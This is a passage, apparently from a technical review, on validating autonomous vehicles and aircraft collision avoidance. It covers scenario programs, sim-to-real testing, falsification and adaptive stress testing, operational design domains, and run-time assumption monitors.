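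The framework's main example is an emergency-braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar has a guaranteed accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too. Engineers can prove this and spend their simulations on the remaining conditions. If the proven conditions make up a share q of the scenes, and tests of the rest give a bound p₂, then

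p = q + (1 − q)p₂.

With q = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.95, the result is 99 percent. But q comes from the program. If rain, snow and narrow vehicles make up half of all scenes instead of a fifth, the result falls to 97.5 percent, even though the sensors are no worse.

In two simplified examples, this one and another about a drone, the method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same computing budget. *ScenicProver* claims soundness only for the simulated system and leaves the difference between the simulated and real systems to future work.

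### The car-detector study

The two *Scenic* papers test the language mainly on SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in images. Fremont and colleagues trained it on scenes rendered by the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The first training set contained 4,000 images, each showing one to four cars. The network's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 83.1 percent on general test images, 85.7 percent on sunny scenes at noon, and 72.8 percent on rainy scenes at midnight. Its overall precision therefore depends on how often the program generates each combination of weather and time of day.

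They next used Scenic to improve a training set that other researchers had captured while the game's AI drove. A network trained on 5,000 of those images had a precision of 62.8 percent on scenes in which one car partly hid another. Replacing 5 percent of the images with such scenes raised this to 68.9 percent without reducing performance on images like the originals. These figures are averages over eight training runs, which varied by several points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

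The third experiment began with a picture of one car that the network had mistaken for three. Fremont and colleagues wrote variants of the scene that changed the car's model and color, its position, or the background. The network's results on these variants suggested that it had trouble with cars close to the camera. When they replaced a tenth of the training images with close-up cars, precision on the general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 percent, while the share of cars detected fell from 92.7 to 91.6 percent. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original picture, precision fell to 78.7 percent. All the test images were rendered, so the experiment does not show that the network would improve on real roads.

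A further test, on a driving agent in the simulator CARLA, comes closer to an emergent hazard. The agent turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light, and the program chose the junction at random. In 2,000 runs on each of two maps, the cars came within 5 meters of each other in about 21 percent of runs on one map and 17 percent on the other. The agent failed most often at junctions of four-lane roads with a turning radius of about 6.5 meters, where both cars often merged into the same lane at once. This conflict arose from the shape of the road and the two cars' behaviors and was not written into the program, although an engineer had to include the second car and have it run the light.

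### Matching programs to real images

A detector may fail on a simulated scene only because the rendering is unrealistic. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) propose testing the detector on real images of the same situation. Their algorithm finds these images by searching the labels that people have attached to sensor data, such as each object's type, position and heading. An image matches if its label lies in the scenario program's support, meaning that the program could have produced it. The algorithm translates the program into equations and inequalities and checks them a few features at a time.

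For five scenarios, they compared the algorithm with three people on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The human results include only images that all three people selected.

| Scenario | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Ego vehicle driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
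| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on, plus 20 more. Sixteen of these were pedestrian images, and eight of those were wrong because of errors in the labels, such as a pedestrian on the sidewalk whose recorded position was in the junction. The remaining 12 of the 20 were correct.

This supports the search method, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether a simulated detector failure also occurred on the matching images. Their algorithm handles only single moments, so it cannot look for a follower who reacts late. It also ignores how probable a match is under the program, so a program would match the same two images whether it gave wrong-way driving a probability of one half or one in a million.

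### Replaying simulated cases on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simulated failures also happen to a real car. In the scenario, a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, turned right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The scenario program drew the pedestrian's start time, the distance they walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation, each uniformly from a range. A run was unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other.

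About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases and replayed them in 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy at a test track in California.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5 percent of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 percent of the other runs were safe. In one run the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian dummy hesitated, and hit it. The software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe runs to planning, in which the car switched between yielding and trying to pass first, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

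This is good evidence that simulation can pick out cases worth testing, though it comes from one maneuver and few runs. Distances in simulation and on the track matched less well. In one case the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 meters, but the real car once came within 1.94 meters. In five attempts at another case, the minimum distance ranged from about 3 to 14 meters. When the researchers simulated four track runs again with the recorded timing, the paths still differed too much for a guarantee about the simulated car to apply to the real one. Possible causes include differences in sensor data, computer hardware and vehicle dynamics.

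The 2 percent is also not an estimate of how often the car would endanger pedestrians, because the uniform ranges are not based on measurements of how people hesitate.

### Programs written from crash reports

Several recent projects use language models to write scenario programs, often from descriptions of real crashes. *ScenicRules* (2026) summarizes each collision report in a paragraph and has Gemini 2.5 Flash turn it into a Scenic program. This takes about 30 seconds, and people typically need to make only minor corrections. *CrashAgent* (2025) and *Chat2Scenic* (2026) also automate scenario generation. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses a different scenario language, OpenSCENARIO DSL.

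Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) give the most detailed account in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*. Their language model reads the text and sketch in a US crash report and fills in a fixed form covering the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rules broken. A template then turns the form into a Scenic program. They sampled 100 of the 2,538 cases in a federal database and compared 50 of the resulting forms with handwritten ones. The model's entries were 100 percent correct for weather and road layout, 98 percent for the rules broken and 97 percent for the vehicles.

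Crash reports partly address the objection that a formal notation doesn't prompt an engineer to write down unfamiliar interactions. One report describes a driver who fell asleep and drifted into oncoming traffic, and another describes a car whose brakes failed before a junction. An engineer who started from a list of normal driving maneuvers might have left out both.

However, the reports leave out much of what a simulation needs, and the pipeline fills the gaps with fixed defaults. If a report gives no speed, the program assumes 10 m/s, and a typical template varies this between 8 and 12 m/s. If the cars in the original crash were traveling at 25 m/s, none of the 2,000 variations generated from the report will reproduce it. If a report does not state the vehicles' relative direction, the pipeline assumes they were approaching each other, because this is the riskiest arrangement. That default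 is reasonable for stress testing, but it means the share of head-on encounters in the simulations cannot be used to estimate their share in real traffic.

Safa and colleagues tested the simulated scenarios with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and found that they consistently triggered the intended rule violations. A program built to recreate a crash should do this, and it does not measure how often Autoware would break the same rules in ordinary traffic.

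### Missing events and guessed weights

Sampling never produces an event outside the program's support. If the program limits reaction times to 2.5 seconds, no simulation will include a driver who takes four seconds to react because they are looking at a phone. A worst-case model with the same limit also excludes this driver. Engineers can use crash reports to extend the support, but only to kinds of events that have already happened.

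When a rare event is in the support, the probability assigned to it can determine the whole result. Suppose both cars in the two-car program travel at 15 m/s instead of 20, and the ego vehicle still stops in 30 meters. The follower avoids a collision if it reacts within about 2.1 seconds. Attentive drivers, with reaction times from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, always stop in time, while drivers who take three seconds because they are looking at a phone always crash. The probability of a collision is then the share of distracted drivers. An engineer who guesses that share is 1 in 100 gets a collision rate ten times higher than one who guesses 1 in 1,000, and running more simulations will not show which guess is right.

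Random sampling is also a slow way to find such drivers. If they make up 1 in 1,000 samples, 300 simulations have about a 74 percent chance of including none of them. Engineers therefore often use search algorithms that steer the simulations toward failures.

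## Searching simulations for interaction failures

Falsification is an automated search for a behavior that violates a specification. It uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. The environment model still limits what can happen, but an algorithm picks the reaction times, speeds and paths. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), one reason to test in specially designed critical scenarios is that driving on public roads, though necessary, does not effectively cover rare incidents in complex situations.

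### Turning a requirement into a number

If a simulation returns only "passed", a search algorithm has no indication of where to look next. Engineers therefore write the requirement in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time. They then calculate the requirement's robustness, a number that measures how far a run is from violating it. Under the rules in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the robustness of "v is at least ε" is v − ε. Joining two requirements with "and" gives the smaller of their values, and "or" gives the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over a period, and "eventually" takes the highest. A run satisfies the requirement if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal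 Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive.

For the requirement "the gap never falls below 2 m", the robustness is

ρ = min over t of (gap(t) − 2).

Take the earlier case of two cars at 15 m/s, 20 meters apart, in which the ego vehicle stops in 30 meters. The follower reacts after r seconds and then needs 18.75 meters to brake. For reaction times between 1.5 and 2 seconds, the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped, when it is

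20 + 30 − 15r − 18.75 = 31.25 − 15r.

A follower who reacts in 1.9 seconds stops 2.75 meters behind the ego vehicle, so ρ = 0.75. One who takes 2 seconds stops 1.25 meters behind, so ρ = −0.75. The second run violates the requirement even though the cars do not touch. A falsification tool can use the drop in ρ to try longer reaction times, whereas random sampling would ignore these results.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) defines the general problem as finding the initial state and input signals that minimize ρ. Any run with ρ < 0 is a counterexample. Because ρ contains nested minimums and maximums, it can change abruptly, so most tools use search methods that do not need its slope.

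One of their benchmarks is a model of a car with an automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The tools set the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so ρ is about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, violating the limit. Uniform random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, because it rarely draws enough high throttle values together. The best conventional tool needed 4.8 simulations on average to find one.

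Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead asked a language model, GPT-5 mini, to propose the inputs. It found a violation of the requirement on the first simulation in all ten attempts. Its prompt included the requirement and the names "throttle" and "speed", which conventional optimizers do not use. It ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements. But on four others it found no violations in 100 simulations, while the best conventional tool found one every time, in fewer than 50 simulations on average. Knowing what the inputs mean can therefore shorten a search considerably but does not make it reliable.

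### Searching for the most likely failure

The run with the lowest robustness may be of little practical use. An oncoming driver can almost always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment, and no controller could prevent it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure under a probabilistic environment model. If F is the set of failure states, sₜ the state at time t and xₜ the disturbance chosen then, the problem is to maximize

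p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

over all runs that end in F.

They treat the simulator as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state includes both the controller under test and its surroundings. The actions are disturbances, meaning anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement.

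1. The simulator starts in a fixed initial state.
2. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance.
3. The simulator advances by one time step, in which the controller responds as it normally would.
4. The simulator reports how likely the disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run came to one.
5. The algorithm receives a reward, and the run continues until it reaches a failure or the time limit.

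The reward has three terms:

R(s, x) = R_F, if the run ends in a failure;

R(s, x) = −d, if the run ends without one;

R(s, x) = log p(x | s), at every earlier step.

R_F is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, such as the closest two aircraft came to each other. The algorithm uses the miss distance to guide its search before it has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a failure, the most likely one has the highest total.

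Suppose one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, so its log-probabilities sum to −6.9. A second crash requires one disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 and two with a probability of 0.9 each, which gives −9.4. A third run has three disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each and misses a crash by one meter, which gives −0.3 − 1 = −1.3. With R_F = 0, the near miss scores best. With R_F = 10, the crashes score 3.1 and 0.6, so the likelier crash scores best. The bonus R_F must therefore be large enough to outweigh the improbability of a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) achieves the same effect by giving failures a reward of zero and all other runs a large penalty.

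Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbance sequences tried so far. At each branching point, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n),

where Q estimates the total reward from that branch onwards, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and n is the number of times the algorithm has taken the branch. The second part favors branches that it has seldom tried, and c determines how strongly. When the algorithm reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new point, completes the run with random disturbances, and updates Q along the path.

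This also works when the simulator's internal state is hidden. The algorithm chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can use the sequence of seeds in place of the hidden state.

Deep reinforcement learning is an alternative to tree search. A neural network receives the state of the simulation and outputs a probability distribution from which the program draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward.

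### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. An aircraft that issues an advisory also sends coordination messages to nearby aircraft, so that they do not both climb or both descend. The study looked for near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

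For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model based on radar data from across US airspace generated the starting positions and the pilots' own maneuvers. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, responding after five seconds to the first and three seconds to later ones, and the sensors had no noise. The search algorithm could therefore influence only the maneuvers that advisories did not dictate, including turns made while following a vertical advisory.

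The researchers searched 100 starting situations, running 2,000 simulations for each, and found near-collisions in 18 of the situations. They drew the situations from a distribution likely to lead to near-collisions and then searched for failures, so the result is not an estimate of risk. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near-collisions.

Several near-collisions depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told one pilot to climb but before the pilot responded. That pilot's aircraft then began climbing from below the other, and the system reversed the advisory too late. Other cases involved fast turns combined with fast descents, pilots who first maneuvered against the advisory, and aircraft that suddenly accelerated toward each other. Most cases had more than one cause.

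With three aircraft flying from points on a circle toward its center, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 starting situations, using 1,000 simulations for each. In some cases all three received the same instruction about their vertical speed, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. If aircraft 1 is to pass above 2 and 2 above 3, then aircraft 2 receives conflicting messages and stays level while 1 passes above it and 3 below. This works as long as 1 is also to pass above 3. If 3 is to pass above 1 instead, every aircraft receives conflicting messages and none gets out of the way.

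This is Rushby's three-component pattern, in which each pair works but the combination fails. Nobody had to write the conflict into the simulator, because it followed from the aircraft, the messages and the pilots' responses. The result is therefore good evidence that search can find an interaction failure without anyone describing it first. However, the ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so the search did not find a failure that experts had missed.

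To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel, one for each system, and rewarded the search for finding near-collisions that occurred with only one system. They first looked for near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, searching from 2,700 starting situations and keeping the ten highest-reward runs for each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained such a near-collision. A search of the same size for near-collisions that occurred only with TCAS found 39 runs.

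In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft met almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and following the reversed advisories led to a third crossing and a near-collision. The pilots complied throughout. ACAS X avoided this by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and keeping them. In other encounters, ACAS X did worse because it alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend quickly.

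The search cannot show which system is safer overall, because the number of failures it finds depends on how it searches. To compare overall safety, Lee and colleagues cite random simulations of nearly six million encounters from the same radar-based model, in which the probability of a near-collision was about 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. The search helped explain the remaining near-collisions, and its results contributed to the safety case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

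### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 11.2 m/s, with no other traffic. The car's simple driving model keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers adapted it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle, so it ignored anyone still on the curb. At each time step, the search algorithm set the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

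Both tree search and deep reinforcement learning found collisions in all three scenarios. The table gives the number of simulated time steps they used. Distances are from the center of the car's lane.

| Scenario | Tree search | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
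| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needed less than 1 percent as many steps as tree search, but in the second scenario it needed 43 percent as many. They also multiplied the average number of steps for tree search by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. Without this factor, tree search would have needed fewer steps in the second scenario. Reinforcement learning still found collisions that were more probable than those tree search found in all three scenarios.

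Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in the first and third scenarios, where the pedestrian moved toward the car. In the second, the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. According to the 2020 paper, the car starts 35 meters from the crosswalk, which it reaches in about 3.1 seconds. By then, a pedestrian who starts 4 meters away and walks at 1.4 m/s is near the middle of the lane. Koren and colleagues blame the car for this collision because it reacted only once the pedestrian was in the road, and they suggest that it should also look for pedestrians beyond the curb.

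The estimated likelihood of this collision depends on the pedestrian model, in which people on average keep their course regardless of where the car is. A real pedestrian might see the car and stop, so the collision may be less likely than the model implies, but the car's late reaction is still a flaw.

Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible under a formal model of blame such as RSS. This would exclude collisions where a pedestrian walks into the car, but also rear-end collisions like the one in the earlier braking example. Engineers looking for emergent hazards should therefore keep all collisions and sort them afterwards.

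### Sensor errors at a junction

Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) made simulated failures part of an automated car's controller in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*. They simulated the car crossing a four-way junction while another car approached from one of the four roads. The disturbances were errors in the automated car's measurements of the other car's position and velocity.

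About 800 million random simulations over three weeks produced roughly 5,000 collisions, which the researchers used as a reference. They then trained diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into new samples, to generate sequences of sensor errors likely to cause a collision. Between 1 and 27 percent of the sequences from the final models caused one, depending on the road the other car came from. These models produced 1,000 sequences in 0.28 seconds, fast enough to use while driving.

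At each step, the new planner generates 200 sequences of errors and simulates where both cars would go. It keeps the 40 runs in which the cars come closest and chooses a path that stays as far as possible from the other car's positions in those runs. In 130,000 simulations each, the new planner had 11 collisions and the original driving model had 29, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

But with either controller, the car failed to reach its destination within the allotted 23 steps in about 86 percent of runs. The collision rates are also hard to interpret, since the original controller's rate in this test was about 35 times the rate of the 5,000 collisions in 800 million simulations. And the other car followed the same driving model in training and testing, so the study did not test how the new planner would handle a driver who behaves differently.

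### What a search can miss

Like random sampling, a search can find only interactions that the simulator can produce. The crosswalk study, for example, had no car behind the ego vehicle. Adding agents helps, but engineers still have to choose them. *Drivora* (2026), a shared platform for search-based testing, connects 12 driving systems and supports tests with several automated vehicles at once.

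A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters without a near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not determine whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed it. Koren and colleagues also warn that adaptive stress testing can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Random testing has an advantage here, because 300 independent simulations without a violation support a statistical bound on the failure rate. That calculation does not apply when an algorithm chooses simulations based on earlier results.

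If a search finds the most likely path to failure, no other single path is more likely. This alone does not bound the total probability of failure, because there may be many paths. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the total is about 0.5 percent.

Concentrating on likely failures can also cause a search to miss other types. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a trade-off between producing many failures and covering their full range, which Wang and colleagues encountered when they simplified their models for speed. When the other car came from the north, the share of generated sequences that caused a collision rose from 0.5 to 2.3 percent, but coverage of the reference collisions fell from 0.90 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

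Some of the failures a search finds are unrealistic. Lee and colleagues thought sudden maneuvers toward another aircraft were even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the effect of early traffic alerts on pilots. Testing with real equipment can remove some errors of this kind. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) replaces the simulated test car with a real one but still simulates the surrounding vehicles, which its algorithm makes more aggressive when the test car copes well.

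### From counterexample to revised contract

A counterexample shows that a controller M and an environment model E do not together ensure the guarantee G. Engineers can change any of the three, and the right choice depends on why the run failed.

Engineers first need to check whether the run could happen outside the simulator. If a simulated car stops faster than its tires allow, they should correct E. If the behavior is merely unusual, they need evidence before they exclude it from the model, because it could still happen on the road.

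If the failure is realistic and a better controller could avoid it, engineers can change the design, as with the car that should look beyond the curb. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes such a change to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline. The environment model, a scenario program, varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position. In earlier work on the system, researchers had searched these conditions for failures, diagnosed their causes, and retrained the network on simulated images, which eliminated several of the failures but not all.

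If no acceptable design avoids the failure, engineers can narrow the contract's assumption. Take the follower who reacts in 2 seconds and stops 1.25 meters behind the ego vehicle. As with the self-checking pair, the engineers have to generalize from the single run to a condition. At 15 m/s and with a gap of 20 meters, the gap stays above 2 meters as long as

31.25 − 15r ≥ 2, so r ≤ 1.95 s.

They could add "the follower reacts within 1.95 seconds" to the assumption, and the contract would hold for this situation. But the ego vehicle cannot make the follower react faster, so the road would be no safer. They could instead change the design by lowering the speed, which would cover more drivers. A common speed of about 13.3 m/s would keep the gap above 2 meters for reaction times of up to 2.5 seconds, by the same calculation as in the first two-car example.

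The aircraft case needs a larger change, because a revised contract would have to cover all three aircraft. It could, for example, require that the pairwise decisions fit a single order from highest to lowest. This would rule out the circular case, but the aircraft would need a way to agree on it in time.

A design change can also create new problems. Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X could intervene earlier to protect against sudden maneuvers, but this would cause more alerts, so its designers have to weigh very rare collisions against frequent interruptions. A car that slows down when followed closely may provoke the driver behind to overtake. Engineers therefore need to repeat the search after each change, with an environment model that includes how people may respond to the new behavior.

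## Restricting the operating domain and checking assumptions in operation

The simplest way to narrow a contract's assumption is to keep the vehicle out of conditions that its engineers have not dealt with. For example, if a car never drives in snow, they don't have to prove that it is safe in snow. Developers of automated vehicles write such limits down as an operational design domain (ODD), which states the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which they designed the vehicle to operate. The contract assumes that the vehicle stays within this domain, so its other assumptions, for instance about grip or other drivers, have to hold only there. Because the weather and other conditions can change during a drive, the vehicle also has to detect when they fall outside the domain and then do something safe.

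### Writing the domain down

The usual definition of an operating domain comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard set of terms for driving automation. It covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as traffic and road features that must be present or absent. SAE's levels of automation depend partly on what happens when a system reaches the edge of its domain. A Level 3 system drives by itself inside its domain but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state on its own. A Level 5 system has no domain restrictions.

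ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) is the international standard for specifying an operating domain. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types, junctions and surfaces), environmental conditions (such as weather, lighting and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Developers can include or exclude conditions, or make one depend on another, and the boundaries must be objective. ASAM, an industry standards association, is developing a machine-readable format so that test software can use the same description.

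ISO distinguishes the domain D from the target operational domain T, the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. If T ⊆ D, the vehicle meets only conditions it was built for. This is the condition E ⊆ A applied to the whole vehicle. ISO generally expects T ⊆ D, but also says that T will often be the larger set, in which case the vehicle needs measures to reduce the risk. It also says that no practical domain definition covers everything that can occur in T.

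A small domain for a highway car could look like this, where e is a behavior of the car and its surroundings and each condition must hold throughout:

D = {e : road = divided highway, v ≤ 20 m/s, rain ≤ 2 mm/h, light = daylight}.

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed. The engineers then have to prove only

M || (E ∩ D) ⊆ G,

so each restriction removes cases from the environment model E.

| Restriction | Cases it removes | Related cases it leaves |
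|---|---|---|
| Divided highway | Ordinary oncoming and crossing traffic | Wrong-way drivers, people beside broken-down cars |
| Ego speed up to 20 m/s | High-speed stops that need a longer sensor range | Other vehicles that drive faster |
| Rain up to 2 mm/h | Downpours that blind the sensors | Roads still wet from earlier rain |
| Daylight | Unlit obstacles at night | Low sun that dazzles the cameras |

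The rain limit is easy to state, but it doesn't guarantee the grip that the proof assumes. A road can still be slippery an hour after the rain has stopped.

D also mixes conditions that the car controls with conditions that it does not. If all four are assumptions, the car can fulfill its contract by taking an exit onto a country road and crashing there. Aminof and colleagues' test for proper assumptions detects this loophole. Moving the road type and the speed limit into the guarantee closes it, because the car must then stay on divided highways at 20 m/s or less. Only the rain and the daylight remain as assumptions.

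*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) presents a more general mathematical model of both terms as a basis for specifying and monitoring domains.

### What people do inside the domain

An operating domain specifies where and when a vehicle drives, but places few limits on what people do there. ISO explicitly separates the domain, which describes operating conditions, from the behavior of traffic participants, which belongs to the scenarios that engineers use for testing. For example, a domain can exclude roads with cyclists, but if it includes those roads, it can't rule out cyclists swerving on them.

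In the example where the ego vehicle brakes for an obstacle with another car 20 meters behind, avoiding both collisions required a common speed of at most about 17.1 m/s. Developers can write that limit into the operating domain and program the ego vehicle to obey it. They could also write "following vehicles stay at least 20 meters behind", but then a driver who closes to 10 meters would take the ego vehicle out of its domain in ordinary traffic.

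Some operating domains do depend on other drivers as a group. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in dense freeway traffic and needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. A car can observe traffic density over many seconds, but not the reaction time of the driver behind it.

The same gap appears when a service grows. Suppose a robotaxi company starts on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 13 m/s. Its cars respond in half a second and brake at 6 m/s², so they stop within about 21 meters. The company then extends the domain in three steps.

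Driving at night adds the assumption that the sensors detect people without daylight. It also brings more tired or drunk drivers, so the limit previously assumed for other drivers' reaction times may no longer hold. Driving in rain adds an assumption about wet grip. If the cars can brake at only 4 m/s², they need about 28 meters to stop. Driving on freeways at 29 m/s raises the dry stopping distance to about 85 meters, so the sensors have to detect obstacles four times as far away as before. Freeways also add merging traffic and make a car that stops in its lane much more dangerous to others.

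The extensions also interact. Day or night, dry or wet, and street or freeway make eight combinations. The original service covered one, so the three extensions add seven. On a wet freeway the stopping distance is about 120 meters, and at night the sensors may not detect obstacles that far away. With ISO's conditional statements, the company could allow freeways at night only when the road is dry, but someone still has to recognize that the combination is a problem.

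### What an assumption monitor does

The University of York advises developers to show that a vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. An assumption monitor does the detection by checking at run time whether the environment still satisfies the proof's assumptions. ISO calls the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain, but its standard does not include requirements for monitoring them.

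A monitor takes sensor readings o, compares them with the assumption A, and triggers a response if they do not fit. The comparison is less straightforward than it sounds, because different situations can produce the same readings. Let B(o) be the set of all environment behaviors that could have produced o. There are three possible results:

- If B(o) ⊆ A, the assumption has held so far.
- If B(o) ∩ A is empty, something has broken the assumption.
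- In all other cases, the readings fit both possibilities.

Suppose a car's operating domain allows up to 2 mm/h of rain and its rain gauge is accurate to within 0.5 mm/h. At a reading of 1.8 mm/h, the true rate is between 1.3 and 2.3 mm/h, so the car could be inside or outside its domain. If the monitor raises the alarm only when the limit has certainly been exceeded, at readings above 2.5 mm/h, it may let the car drive in too much rain. If it raises the alarm whenever the limit might have been exceeded, at readings above 1.5 mm/h, it will sometimes stop a car that is still inside its domain.

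### A second model for the environment

In *Analysis and Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems via Environmental Domain Knowledge & Modeling*, DeVries, Fredericks and Cheng present Aether, a method that uses the same environment model at design time and in operation. Engineers model the environment as a second system that interacts with the one they are designing, so each output of one is an input of the other. The paper's example is a baby monitor with a scale and a motion sensor. It sounds an alarm unless it measures at least one pound and has detected motion within the last three seconds.

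The environment model lists the situations the engineers expect. When the crib is empty, there is no motion, the weight is under 1 pound, and the alarm should sound. When the child is in the crib, the weight is between 1 and 15 pounds, and the alarm should sound only if the child is not moving.

At design time, a solver searches for a situation that the environment model allows but in which the baby monitor fails. If it finds none, the design works in every situation the model allows. In operation, Aether evaluates both models whenever the device reads a sensor or switches the alarm. The design has not been verified for situations outside the environment model, even if the device appears to be working.

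Suppose a cat climbs in with the child. The scale reads 18 pounds and the sensor detects motion, so the baby monitor stays silent, as specified, even though the cat could smother the child. Checking only the device's own requirements would find no violation. Aether flags the situation because 18 pounds exceeds the 15-pound limit, and DeVries and colleagues suggest that the device should then sound an alarm.

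This is some of the better evidence that explicit environment models can help with emergent hazards, because the engineers did not have to include a cat in the model. They listed what they expected, and the check flagged something that was not on the list.

Detection still depends on the particular weights. A 6-pound baby and an 8-pound cat weigh 14 pounds together, which the environment model accepts. A healthy baby who grows past 15 pounds would trigger the flag every night. DeVries and colleagues describe a child who leaves the crib just as a cat enters, which the two sensors cannot distinguish from a child alone. A scale that keeps returning the same weight would also make the check unreliable. Their demonstration is a worked example on models, with no measured detection rates.

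### Learning the domain from simulations

With Aether, someone must write down the expected conditions, but engineers often do not know the conditions in which a neural network works. Torfah and colleagues therefore learned monitors for the Boeing taxiing system, in which a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centerline. They used VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that runs simulations drawn from a scenario program and records where the system fails.

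The aircraft had to come within 2.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers ran 500 simulations and labeled a moment safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the 10 time steps starting 5 steps later. The monitor had to predict that label, which would give the aircraft time to respond.

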